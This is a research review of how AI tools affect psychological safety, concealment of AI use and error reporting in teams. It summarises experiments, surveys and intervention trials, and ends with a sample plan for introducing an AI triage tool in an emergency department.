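### AI teammates that disagree

The clearest experimental evidence that AI changes psychological safety comes from Yan, Han and colleagues (2025), in *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration*. They recruited 905 adults online and formed 572 groups of three, which discussed a task by text chat for ten minutes. Some groups were entirely human. In others, AI agents with names such as Kevin secretly took one or two of the places. Supportive agents encouraged people and sought agreement, while contrarian agents questioned assumptions and argued against the emerging consensus. Participants correctly identified only 31 percent of their AI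 teammates.

Everyone then filled in Edmondson's seven-item scale. People with one contrarian AI scored 0.67 standard deviations lower than people in all-human groups (95 percent confidence interval 0.33 to 1.01), and those with two scored 0.88 standard deviations lower (0.32 to 1.44). Judging by the spread of answers to the seven items, a drop of 0.67 standard deviations is about 0.9 points on the seven-point scale, as large as the gap between the two similar teams in Edmondson's study that scored 5.0 and 5.9. Supportive agents made no significant difference.

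Both figures probably describe only one of the three tasks, because the statistical model estimated a separate effect for each task. Yan and colleagues present the drop as general, and the creative-writing groups at least fit that claim. Their median totals (out of 49) were about 40 with supportive agents, 35 with one contrarian agent and 33 with two. Groups with two AIs had only one human respondent, so their scores measure how one person felt, not a belief the team shared.

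Contrarian AI mostly did not change people's performance, measured by comparing each person's solo attempts at a task before and after the discussion. The exception was an analytical task in which people ranked items salvaged from a plane crash by their value for surviving the cold and were scored against an expert's ranking. On that task, people with one contrarian AI improved 0.88 standard deviations more than people in all-human groups, although they probably felt less psychologically safe.

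This is evidence that something can lower psychological safety without making people less accurate. It does not show that discomfort helps, because people with two supportive agents also improved more than all-human groups on this task, by 0.62 standard deviations. The agents may have known more about winter survival. The contrarian agent also seemed to make group discussion worse, which the individual scores don't measure. Raters who did not know which groups contained AI scored discussions with one contrarian agent 0.86 standard deviations lower than all-human discussions.

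The participants mostly thought they were talking to people, so the experiment shows how people react to a teammate who keeps disagreeing. They might react less strongly to a tool that they know cannot think badly of them. The agents' choice of words explained little of the drop in psychological safety, and Yan and colleagues suggest that timing or turn-taking may matter more. The participants were also strangers who had only ten minutes to form a belief about their team.

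A much smaller study suggests how an AI that a group knows it is using could make it easier to speak. Toshiki Otsuka and Yuki Murai (in *Proceedings of the 20th International Conference on Knowledge, Information and Creativity Support*, ed. Hayama, 2025) studied two focus groups using an AI tool that sorts a group's notes into clusters, links them in a diagram and writes them up, with people checking and editing each step. The tool could have pushed the groups into agreeing too early, but the researchers found that it worked more as a source of questions, because its proposals differed from the groups' own understanding.

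Correcting a machine's draft embarrasses no one in the room, so a slightly wrong summary may make it easier for a quiet member to say what they meant. This is an inference from two focus groups with no comparison group, so the evidence is only suggestive. The researchers also noticed a delay between agreeing with a conclusion and feeling that it was the group's own. A member who has accepted the AI's summary may still have doubts that come out only later.

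### What people think of colleagues who use AI

Using AI carries an interpersonal risk if colleagues think less of people who do it. Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025), in *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI*, ran four preregistered experiments with 4,439 people. Participants expected others to see them as less competent and less motivated if they used AI at work, and others did see AI users that way.

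*Impressions of employees who use AI at work* (2024), an earlier poster by the same researchers, found that people rated employees who got help from AI as lazier, less diligent and less competent than employees who got help elsewhere or had none. In a hiring task designed to reward careful choices, participants who did not use AI themselves hired AI users less often.

The penalty also appears when the work is identical. In an experiment described in *Research: The hidden penalty of using AI at work* (Acar, Gai and colleagues, 2025), reviewers judged the same code and were told different things only about how the engineer had written it. Those who believed the engineer had used AI rated the engineer's competence 9 percent lower, and the penalty was larger for women and older workers. Patients may react similarly. In *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary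 care*, 1,030 people read fictional advertisements for family doctors. They rated doctors who said they used AI as less warm and less competent, and were less willing to book an appointment with them.

According to *How Employee–AI Collaboration Influences Coworkers' Helping Behaviour*, coworkers tend to see people who work with AI as dependent on it and so tend to help them less. That matters because a colleague's help may be the best check available to someone who is unsure whether the AI's answer is right.

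In a 2026 experiment by the software company Atlassian, 961 American office workers judged the same email. Those who read that the writer had used AI were 24 percentage points less likely to recommend the writer for a prominent project. This gap almost disappeared among participants who said that their own teams celebrate AI use. Atlassian did not assign people to such teams, and many of them may work in technology, so attitudes in their industry could explain the difference as well as anything their teams did. Atlassian also has a commercial interest in workplaces that welcome AI.

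None of these experiments measured psychological safety, and participants were judging strangers. But the experiments randomly assigned who read about AI, so they can show that mentioning AI caused the lower ratings. They are the strongest evidence here that introducing a tool creates a new interpersonal risk.

### How many people hide their AI use?

If people are penalized for admitting they use AI, some will hide it. *Should You Tell Your Colleagues You Use AI?*, from Duke University's Fuqua School of Business, lists this among the possible results. Most of the figures on how many people hide their AI use come from organizations with something to sell.

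The largest survey is Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues' *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), which covered 48,340 people in 47 countries. KPMG, which advises companies on AI, funded it with the University of Melbourne, whose researchers worked independently. SAP's subsidiary WalkMe, which sells tools that guide employees through other software, published two surveys. Lichtenberg (2025) covered the first, of more than 1,000 American workers, in Fortune. The polling company Propeller Insights conducted the second, of 2,037 workers, which Lichtenberg described in *Workers are lying less about AI—but they've developed a worse habit* (2026). Atlassian also surveyed 1,006 American office workers alongside its experiment.

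| Survey | When | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Melbourne and KPMG | Late 2024 to early 2025 | 57% had presented AI content as their own or avoided revealing their use |
| WalkMe | 2025 | 48.8% had hidden AI use to avoid judgment, and 48.7% had passed off AI work as their own |
| WalkMe | 2026 | 32.5% had passed off AI work as their own |
| Atlassian | Spring 2026 | Nearly 80% were open about their use with managers and peers |

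The figures do not necessarily conflict. A person can be generally open about using AI and still have concealed it once, and the surveys covered different countries. WalkMe's two surveys suggest that concealment is falling, which would make sense as AI use becomes ordinary, but two samples from a vendor are weak evidence of a trend. The surveys may also understate concealment, since people who hide their AI use at work may hide it from a survey too.

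Even if employees hid their AI use less, they would not necessarily check its output more. In WalkMe's 2026 survey, 90 percent of workers felt confident using AI, although only 24.6 percent said it worked on the first try. In *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), the University of Melbourne and KPMG's full report of the larger survey, 66 percent of employees who used AI had relied on its output without evaluating it, including 24 percent who had done so only rarely. Fifty-six percent had made mistakes in their work because of AI.

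Rules may also encourage secrecy. In the same survey, 67 percent of employees whose organizations banned generative AI had used it in ways that broke rules or risked company information, compared with 33 percent of those whose organizations had no policy. Managers may have imposed some bans because staff were already misusing the tools. Either way, an employee who breaks a ban has to admit it to report an AI mistake.

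### Admitting "I don't know"

AI may also make it harder to ask a colleague a question. Canadian HR Reporter's *AI makes it harder for workers to admit 'I don't know'* (2026) describes a survey of 10,417 workers in North America, Latin America, Europe and Australia. Fifty-six percent said AI made it feel riskier to admit not knowing something. The figure was 71 percent among workers aged 18 to 29 and 44 percent among those 45 and older. Thirty-seven percent of all respondents said they had pretended to know something at work in the previous six months. Use.ai published the survey, and it is unclear who paid for it.

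Asking for help already carries some interpersonal risk, and AI could add to it. In the survey, 49% of workers said that managers and colleagues expected them to ask AI before asking a person. A triage nurse with a question about a patient might worry about seeming inexperienced, and also that her colleague will wonder why she did not ask the AI.

The survey has no figures from before AI and relies on workers' own opinions about what has changed. Younger workers may always have found it riskier to admit ignorance, because they have had less time to prove themselves. But they do seem wary of AI. The consultancy Seramount surveyed more than 1,800 American white-collar workers and found that those under 30 were less eager than older colleagues to build AI skills (Lin, 2026, *Only 18% of Gen Z workers want to build AI skills*). Lin links this to a fear of stigma, which research on AI users suggests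 is justified.

When people rely on AI, they also have fewer conversations that could teach them it is safe to ask for help. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on AI at work and in education* reports that about half of employees choose AI over working with peers or supervisors. Harjinder Gill, a psychologist at the University of Guelph, told Canadian HR Reporter that people who always turn to AI miss chances to form the bonds that make them willing to ask for help.

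### Why hidden use also hides errors

When someone hides that AI wrote part of a report, a colleague reviewing it has no reason to look for typical AI mistakes, such as references to articles that do not exist. If the author later finds a mistake, telling the team what happened means admitting both the error and the hidden use of AI. If the author instead reports it as a personal slip, nobody responsible for the tool learns that it failed. Inspectors of the US veterans' health service had a similar problem, because no label showed which notes AI had helped to write.

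Suppose a team uses AI for 1,000 pieces of work, and 60 of them contain an AI error. In 30 of those 60, the author hides having used AI. Team members notice 24 of the errors, 12 in the work where AI use is hidden and 12 in the work where it is not.

| | Noticed | Mentioned to the team | Described as AI errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open use | 12 | 9 (75%) | 9 |
| Hidden use | 12 | 3 (25%) | 0 |

The team hears of nine AI errors. Had everyone been open and mentioned 75 percent of all the AI errors, it would have heard of 18. The team will probably think the tool is about twice as reliable as it would have with full openness, so members have less reason to check it. Someone whose AI mistake becomes public will look unusually careless, which gives everyone else another reason to keep quiet. Low psychological safety and concealment could therefore reinforce each other. The example is invented,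 and nobody appears to have tested whether concealment reduces error reporting in real teams.

### Job insecurity and monitoring

A tool can also make people feel less safe by threatening their jobs. But in the University of Melbourne and KPMG survey, only 17 percent of employees in organizations that used AI said at the start of 2025 that it had reduced their job security, while 37 percent said their job security had increased because of it.

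Fear of being replaced could make employees either less or more willing to talk about an AI tool's mistakes. Dan Adika, WalkMe's chief executive, told Lichtenberg that employees who teach an AI system their job make themselves easier to replace, and that a team of ten might shrink to three. Employees with that fear could be slow to explain how they catch the tool's mistakes, because that knowledge makes them useful. They might also be keen to report its errors, to show that the employer still needs people, but colleagues might then dismiss a genuine warning as self-interest. Adika's account is an opinion, not a research finding, and his company sells AI-related software. No study covered here measured job insecurity alongside error reporting.

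Increased monitoring seems more common than lost job security. In the same survey, 42 percent of employees said AI had increased staff monitoring, and 13 percent said it had reduced it. The researchers warn that staff may trust their employer less if they see monitoring as a sign of distrust. Gill suggested that managers may also feel that employees are using AI to check up on them, which could make a manager defensive when a nurse raises an objection based on the tool.

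Monitoring and job insecurity could explain part of the link that Kim and colleagues found, but the survey figures do not show whether the employees who reported either one also felt less psychologically safe. The closest evidence on monitoring comes from Almog's experiments, in which workers followed good AI advice less often once they knew someone could see how much they relied on it. No one has tested whether people also report fewer of a tool's mistakes when managers can see their overrides.

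## Which methods of strengthening psychological safety have been tried when new technology arrives, and do they work?

Several methods make people feel somewhat safer at work or speak up more often, but nobody seems to have tested whether any of them helps a team catch or escalate an AI tool's mistakes. The best trials took place in offices, a drug factory and simulated operating rooms, and none involved a new automated system. The most relevant study of newly introduced technology followed hospitals learning a new form of heart surgery in the late 1990s. It compared hospitals that had handled the change differently, but did not assign them to a method.

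### Sixteen hospitals learn a new operation

Surgeons normally split the breastbone to reach the heart, but in the new operation they worked through a small cut between the ribs. They threaded a tiny balloon into the aorta, the body's main artery, and inflated it there instead of clamping the artery from outside. Because the surgeon could not see or feel the balloon, an anesthesiologist followed it on ultrasound, and a nurse and the technician running the heart-lung machine watched for signs that it had moved. The first person to notice a problem might now be someone well below the surgeon in rank.

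Edmondson, Bohmer and Pisano (2001), in *Disrupted Routines*, studied 16 hospitals that adopted the technique. They conducted 165 interviews and ranked the hospitals by how far each had taken it up, using data on all 669 such operations in the first six months. Size, resources, academic status, past innovation and senior managers' support did not explain the ranking. But all 16 had top-tier departments, so they may have been too similar for these factors to show an effect.

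The teams did differ in how they learned. The researchers describe four steps: enrollment (choosing and motivating the team), preparation, early trials and reflection. *Framing for Learning* (Edmondson, 2003) compares some of the hospitals under invented names. "Mountain", a community hospital, became one of the most successful users of the technique, while "Chelsea", a leading academic center, gave it up.

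| Step | Mountain | Chelsea |
|---|---|---|
| Enrollment | The surgeon chose people who had worked together before and told them the project depended on them | The team consisted of the heads of each specialty, and the surgeon had no part in choosing them |
| Preparation | The whole team did a dry run and discussed how they would need to communicate | The team did a dry run without the surgeon |
| Early trials | The same people did the first 15 operations, six of them in the first week, and kept to similar patients for the first 30 | Communication was back to normal after four to six operations |
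| Reflection | The whole team reviewed the early cases together | No reviews |

Chelsea's surgeon had already done 60 of these operations elsewhere and thought only the others needed training. He chose not to wear a head camera, so a nurse could not see a bleeding artery that he could. Mountain's surgeon was more junior and often wore one, which let people watch and ask why he had done something. The Chelsea surgeon's expertise with the technology evidently did not make up for leaving his team out.

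Each step plausibly lowers interpersonal risk. People who know why the leader chose them have reason to think their observations are wanted. A rehearsal lets a nurse interrupt a surgeon for the first time without a patient on the table, and a review gives her a time to raise anything she kept to herself.

Edmondson and her co-authors compared the seven most successful hospitals with the seven least successful. They found psychological safety during the trials at all seven of the most successful and at two of the others. If safety had nothing to do with success, a split at least that lopsided would occur about 2 percent of the time. But that calculation assumes the ratings are accurate, and the researchers based them on interviews. A team may describe itself as more open when its project is going well, and success may make people bolder. The researchers said their sample was too small for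 statistical tests and that their ideas "remain speculative".

The study also cannot separate the effects of the four steps from one another or from the effect of the kind of surgeon who takes them. Keeping the team together, for example, did not predict success overall. One hospital, "Decorum", allowed only staff who had attended the training to do the operation, and still abandoned the operation. A nurse there said she might whisper a concern to the anesthesiologist instead of telling the surgeon. At Edmondson's "Regional Heart Center", the first six operations went badly with changing staff, and the next 15 went more smoothly after the hospital brought back its original team.

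For teams that receive AI tools, the larger limitation is that the ranking measured how much hospitals used the technique, not how many errors their teams caught. A hospital could have scored well by using the technique widely but badly, just as a firm can have many employees who use AI but never check its output.

### Leaders who ask for input

An inclusive leader admits they can miss things, asks people what they have seen and responds without irritation. At six of the seven successful heart-surgery hospitals, team members recalled the surgeon saying he needed to hear from them. Such invitations change what people expect to happen if they speak up.

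In a 2006 survey of 23 neonatal intensive-care units, Ingrid Nembhard and Edmondson found that staff in higher-status professions felt more psychologically safe than staff in lower-status ones. The gap was smaller where leaders were inclusive, and staff in units with more psychological safety were more engaged in improving care. This suggests that leaders' invitations to contribute matter most to the lowest-ranking staff, but a survey cannot establish that the invitations came before the feeling of safety.

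The study closest to AI tools, *Inclusive Leadership, Psychological Safety, AI Readiness, and Nurses' AI Literacy* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), is also a survey. It followed 1,334 nurses at 10 Chinese hospitals from September 2025 to March 2026. The analysis related nurses' initial ratings of their leaders to their psychological safety and readiness for AI three months later, and related those two measures to their AI literacy after another three months.

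Inclusive leadership had no direct link with AI literacy. Its indirect links were .258 through psychological safety, .082 through readiness and .049 through both in turn, so about four-fifths of the total indirect link involved psychological safety.

These figures are weak evidence about error detection. Nurses rated their own AI literacy on 12 statements about awareness, use, evaluation and ethics, and the study did not test whether they could catch a wrong output. A nurse who feels at ease may be more willing to rate herself as competent. The model also cannot show whether literacy rose, because it uses literacy scores from only the last survey. Nurses who already understood AI in September could have felt safer in December because of it.

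The experiment with medical students and a surgeon is still the strongest test of a leader's invitation to speak up, but it does not show whether the effect lasts.

*Maybe I'm not that approachable* reports that simulation research has focused almost entirely on teaching subordinates to be braver, and it examines leaders instead. In its 13 simulations, obstetricians made scripted errors or behaved unprofessionally while 39 colleagues, who did not know about the script, decided whether to object. Twelve faculty members then discussed in interviews how leaders encourage or discourage objections. This is a promising way to make leaders notice their effect on others, but the study did not test whether it changed their teams' later behavior.

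### Regular one-to-one meetings

The best evidence that a workplace can deliberately raise psychological safety comes from a trial at Sandoz, a generic drug maker then owned by Novartis. *Fostering Psychological Safety in Teams* (Castro, Englmaier and Guadalupe, 2022) first reported the trial, and *Managing Culture* (Fernández Castro, 2025) gives the details.

In September 2021, the researchers randomly divided 684 teams of office staff into three groups. Managers in two of the groups received a one-page guide, an email asking them to hold regular one-to-one meetings and three reminders over the following weeks. One group's guide told managers to use the meetings to learn about each person's needs and aspirations, for example by asking team members to bring a topic that mattered to them. The other group's guide told managers to find and remove obstacles to people's work. Managers in the control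 group learned only that a study of meeting habits was under way.

The two guides rely on different mechanisms. People whose manager takes an interest in them may expect a kinder response to an awkward remark. Asking people what is getting in the way invites them to report problems, which sounds closer to what a team with a faulty AI tool needs.

After about six weeks, the researchers compared scores for the 544 teams that had answered both surveys. They measured psychological safety as the average agreement, from 0 to 100, with two statements, one about feeling safe to share feedback with colleagues and one about the team valuing different perspectives.

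| Change compared with control teams | Needs guide | Obstacles guide |
|---|---|---|
| All teams | +1.7* | +0.8 |
| Lowest third at the start | +4.9* | +1.0 |
| Middle third | +0.6 | +2.9* |
| Highest third | −0.4 | −0.9 |

(An asterisk marks a statistically significant change.)

The needs guide raised scores by 0.14 standard deviations, with an approximate 95 percent confidence interval from 0.2 to 3.2 points. That would move an average team from the 50th to about the 56th percentile. The trial does not show that the needs guide is better than the obstacles guide, because the difference of about 0.9 points is probably within the range of chance.

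The effect is small, but emails and a one-page guide cost very little, and some managers probably ignored them. The results for the lowest and middle thirds suggest that managers should get to know their people before asking about obstacles. Fernández Castro rightly treats this pattern as exploratory, since it comes from splitting the sample.

A second survey included a statement about feeling free to speak one's mind "without fear of negative consequences" in the organization as a whole. Neither guide significantly changed the answers. The researchers conclude that norms form locally, within a team. The guides may instead have done little to reduce the fear of speaking up, since this statement describes interpersonal risk more directly than the two about the team and was the only one whose answers did not change. Because both the wording and the group differed, it is impossible to tell which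 explanation is right.

The trial measured no errors, reports or escalations, and it ended after about six weeks.

### Teaching people what to say

Speaking-up training usually teaches a set phrase or sequence. Under the two-challenge rule, for example, a person states a concern, asks how the other person sees it and raises the concern again if the answer does not address it. A triage nurse might say to the physician, "The AI ranks this man as able to wait, but he is sweating and short of breath. What do you make of it?" The set wording spares the nurse from inventing a tactful way to disagree while the patient waits. If everyone in the department has learned it, the physician is also more likely to hear it as routine.

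*Trade-offs between voice and silence*, a study of oncology staff, cites research in which teaching anesthesia residents the rule led them to challenge other physicians more often and more effectively in simulations. Raemer, Kolbe and Minehart (2015), in *Improving anesthesiologists' ability to speak up in the operating room*, randomly assigned practicing anesthesiologists to a workshop or a control group and found that the workshop did not significantly improve speaking up. Only 25 percent of participants challenged a fellow anesthesiologist. Long-established habits may explain the difference between the residents and the practicing doctors.

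Chen, Wu and Kang (2023) reviewed 11 studies in *Assertive communication training for nurses to speak up* and found that training improved how often or how well nurses spoke up, but not their attitudes or confidence. Another review, *Influences of Infection Prevention and Control Practices for Transmissible Infections*, describes a Swiss trial of hygiene training with 85 doctors and nurses. Neither simulation nor video training significantly raised psychological safety, although the simulation group reported being more willing to speak up.

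Perhaps training gives people words for raising concerns without changing how risky they think it is to speak up. A department could then get more escalations while its survey scores stayed flat. Attitudes can also improve without a change in behavior. *A systematic review exploring the content and outcomes of interventions* describes a program in which interns watched videos of senior physicians recalling times they had struggled to be assertive. The interns became more positive about speaking up to seniors, but they did no better in exercises with people acting as patients. Managers who want more escalation therefore need to observe it, because questionnaires can miss a change or suggest one that did not happen.

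Broader communication training had a small effect on psychological safety in one trial. Kobayashi (2025), in *Effectiveness of a Group-Based Psychological Safety Intervention to Prevent Workplace Bullying*, randomly assigned departments at a Japanese drug plant so that colleagues trained together. Trained employees attended one three-hour session on handling stress and expressing disagreement, and watched a review video a month later. They practiced what to say when making a difficult request or asking a colleague to work differently.

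Psychological safety with supervisors and with the team rose by about a fifth of a standard deviation compared with the untrained departments. Employees then became more likely to consult others, which fits the idea that feeling safer leads people to ask for help. But the employees rated themselves and knew they had received training, and the plant had only 14 departments, so one or two unusual departments could have influenced the result. All the plant's managers had also attended a separate course on empathetic leadership, so the same session might do less where managers have had no such training.

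### Briefings and debriefings

In a briefing, a team agrees before work starts on what could go wrong and who will speak up about it. In a debriefing afterward, the team reviews what happened. Both set aside time for people to speak, so nobody has to interrupt. For a team with an AI tool, the debriefing is also the natural place to compare notes on where the tool fails.

*Antecedents of Workplace Psychological Safety in Public Safety and Frontline Healthcare*, a 2025 scoping review, reports that TeamGAINS, a structured debriefing method, significantly improved people's sense of psychological safety in healthcare simulations. It emphasizes inclusive leadership and reflection by the whole team.

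How the leader runs a debriefing affects how safe the team feels. *A systematic review exploring the content and outcomes of interventions* includes Dufresne's 2007 dissertation, which studied debriefings after a simulated emergency in anesthesia. Teams felt less safe when the leader made negative judgments, and when the leader combined stating opinions with asking questions in the first ten minutes. The two-challenge rule recommends the same combination, but as a way for junior people to be heard. When a leader opens with an opinion, the others learn which answer the leader wants.

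In ordinary hospital work, the evidence comes from several methods used together. One emergency department combined staff huddles, role-play, debriefings and one-to-one meetings. Its teamwork scores were then higher than those of an intensive-care unit that did not use these methods, though the two units had started with similar scores. The scores covered speaking up, but the researchers did not report those results separately. In another study, the same facilitator ran meetings with two new project teams, and psychological safety developed fully in only one of them. The researcher attributed the difference to a stable core of members and a tradition of shared decisions. A triage department with rotating shifts might benefit less from debriefings because its team members keep changing.

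A debriefing about an AI tool needs the tool's logs as well as people's recollections, which can be unreliable. But the logs may show who accepted a wrong ranking. Removing names before the meeting would keep the discussion on the tool, although on a small team everyone may know who it was anyway.

### Blame-free reviews and reporting channels

"Blame-free" usually means that people are not punished for honest mistakes but remain accountable for reckless conduct. A blame-free review makes it less risky to admit an error. If the review leads to a visible repair, people also have reason to think the next report will be worthwhile.

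*Educational interventions affecting medication error reporting*, a 2026 systematic review, is more relevant than most of the evidence because it includes data on actual reports. It covers 14 studies of programs lasting from two hours to four years. Reporting rates rose after the programs, but staff attitudes to reporting changed inconsistently. Education worked better when hospitals combined it with measures such as anonymous electronic reporting, better feedback or visible support from leaders.

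Most of the studies did not assign participants randomly. Hospitals may start such programs when reporting is unusually low, in which case some of the rise would have happened anyway. Without an audit, a rise in reports could mean that staff were making more errors. The pattern is still useful to a manager choosing between training alone and training combined with a better reporting form and replies to the reports.

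Some programs are never evaluated for their effect on reporting. *"Just" Speaking Up Requires Increasing Psychological Safety* (Silva, Henricksen and colleagues, 2025) describes an American children's hospital that added psychological safety to its staff training after event reporting had fallen. The hospital trained about 2,000 new employees and then surveyed one ward with open-ended questions. Staff described less anxiety and better relationships. One of them questioned a resident who had not ordered a rescue drug for a patient with seizures and, when that failed, persuaded a senior physician that the patient needed it. This is an example of good escalation, but the study does not give the number of events reported before and after the training, so it cannot show that the training reversed the decline.

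Channels for reporting AI errors, such as the AI flag in some hospitals' safety reports, are new, and nobody has published evidence that they increase the share of these errors that staff report. Psychological safety also cannot help staff flag an AI error if they do not realize that AI was involved.

### How few studies count errors

*A systematic review exploring the content and outcomes of interventions* gives the best overview of the evidence, which is thin. O'Donovan and McAuliffe screened 3,344 records and found only 14 healthcare interventions aimed at psychological safety or speaking up. They widened the search to include speaking up because few studies dealt with psychological safety itself. Only three measured psychological safety as an outcome. Two found an improvement, and the third was the study of two project teams with different results.

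In one of the 14 studies, serious events and near misses that required a formal investigation fell markedly after a course on questioning authority. Because the number of near misses investigated depends on both errors and reporting, the fall could reflect fewer errors or less reporting. In another, reports about unprofessional behavior rose over three years, which may be a sign of success. None of the 14 studies dealt with an automated tool.

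Later reviews have not changed these findings much. The 2025 scoping review found limited research on tested interventions. Augusto and colleagues concluded that nurse managers' leadership is not enough without support from the wider organization. Of the methods covered here, one-to-one meetings were tested in the largest trial, and their effect on psychological safety was small.

### Advice written for AI tools

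In a 2026 article for leaders whose teams use generative AI, Seth and Edmondson argue that AI errors weaken people's confidence in their own judgment, though they present no data. If so, older methods such as inviting people to speak may not be enough, because people have to trust a doubt before they voice it. Teams may also need training on how automated aids fail, although in Skitka's experiment such training reduced only one kind of error.

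The *NAVIGATE‐AI Nursing Framework* recommends protecting nurses who report or override a tool. A hospital can quickly add this protection to its policy, but whether nurses believe it depends on what happens to the first few who report or override a tool. No study has followed a hospital through that period.

### A plan for one department

Suppose an emergency department with 48 nurses in six shift teams is about to receive an AI triage tool. A plan could use the methods above, with the following evidence for each step. "Tested" means the step has been tested with an automated aid or, for a survey or error count, as a measure. "Borrowed" means the step is supported by evidence from other settings.

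| Week | Step | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| −6 | Survey psychological safety by shift team | Tested as a measure |
| −5 | Ask each nurse to judge practice cases that include wrong AI rankings | Tested as a measure |
| −4 | Leaders explain why the department wants the tool and ask for doubts about it | Borrowed from surgery |
| −2 | Teach staff how automated aids mislead people | Tested, on students with a simple aid |
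| −1 | Rehearse disagreeing with the tool, using a set phrase | Borrowed from simulations, with mixed results |
| 1 | Name someone on each shift who may overrule or pause the tool | Untested |
| 1–8 | Begin with one kind of patient and, where possible, the same nurses | Borrowed from surgery |
| 1–12 | Hold weekly debriefings with the tool's logs | Borrowed from surgery and simulations |
| 1–12 | Hold regular one-to-one meetings | Borrowed from office teams |
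| 1 onward | Offer a quick way to report AI errors and near misses, and answer every report | Untested for AI errors |
| 13 | Repeat the survey | Tested as a measure |
| 26 | Repeat the practice cases, audit the tool's rankings and decide what to change | Untested as a package |

The survey should be anonymous, and managers should see only team averages. Sandoz had averages only for teams with at least five answers, which is a sensible rule for shift teams of eight. A few added questions about overriding the tool would help.

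For the practice cases, each nurse could judge 20 patients, five of them with a wrong ranking. That gives 240 chances to catch an error across the department. If nurses catch 40 percent before the tool arrives and 50 percent six months later, the 10-point difference would just exceed the margin of error of about 9 points. The second round needs different cases of the same difficulty, because nurses would remember the first ones. Half the nurses could start with one set and half with the other, then switch.

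The first weeks should be deliberately slow. Mountain's team kept to similar patients for 30 operations before taking more varied cases. A triage department could begin with patients whose condition physicians will soon confirm, such as adults with chest pain, so that nurses quickly learn whether their doubts about the tool were justified. A physician would have to see these patients promptly regardless of the tool's output.

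The debriefings can stay short if they always cover a ranking somebody overrode, a ranking somebody should have overridden and a patient the tool got right when the nurse did not. Including the last kind keeps people from learning to distrust the tool altogether. The leader should ask questions before giving an opinion. In the one-to-one meetings, a nurse who would not tell the group that she has stopped checking may tell her manager.

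A flat survey score at 13 weeks would not prove that the plan had failed. The one-to-one meetings at Sandoz raised scores by 1.7 points, on a scale where team averages had a standard deviation of 12. The researchers needed hundreds of teams to detect that change, and this department has six. A sharp fall in one team's score would be more informative and worth discussing with that team.

At 26 weeks, the department has reason to continue if nurses are catching more planted errors and reporting more real ones. If reports have risen but detection has not, the next change should be to the work itself, for instance having nurses record their own ranking before they see the AI's. If the audit keeps finding errors but few are still being reported, staff may have stopped looking for them or stopped believing that anyone will respond. The confidential conversations are the quickest way to find out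 which.

One department cannot tell whether any improvement came from the plan or from six months of experience with the tool. It could randomly assign three teams to start the debriefings and one-to-one meetings at once and three to start in week 14, while all six get the training, the reporting channel and someone who can overrule the tool. Six teams would still be far too few for a firm answer. The direct test outlined earlier would need about 150 teams, or 25 departments of this size following the same plan.
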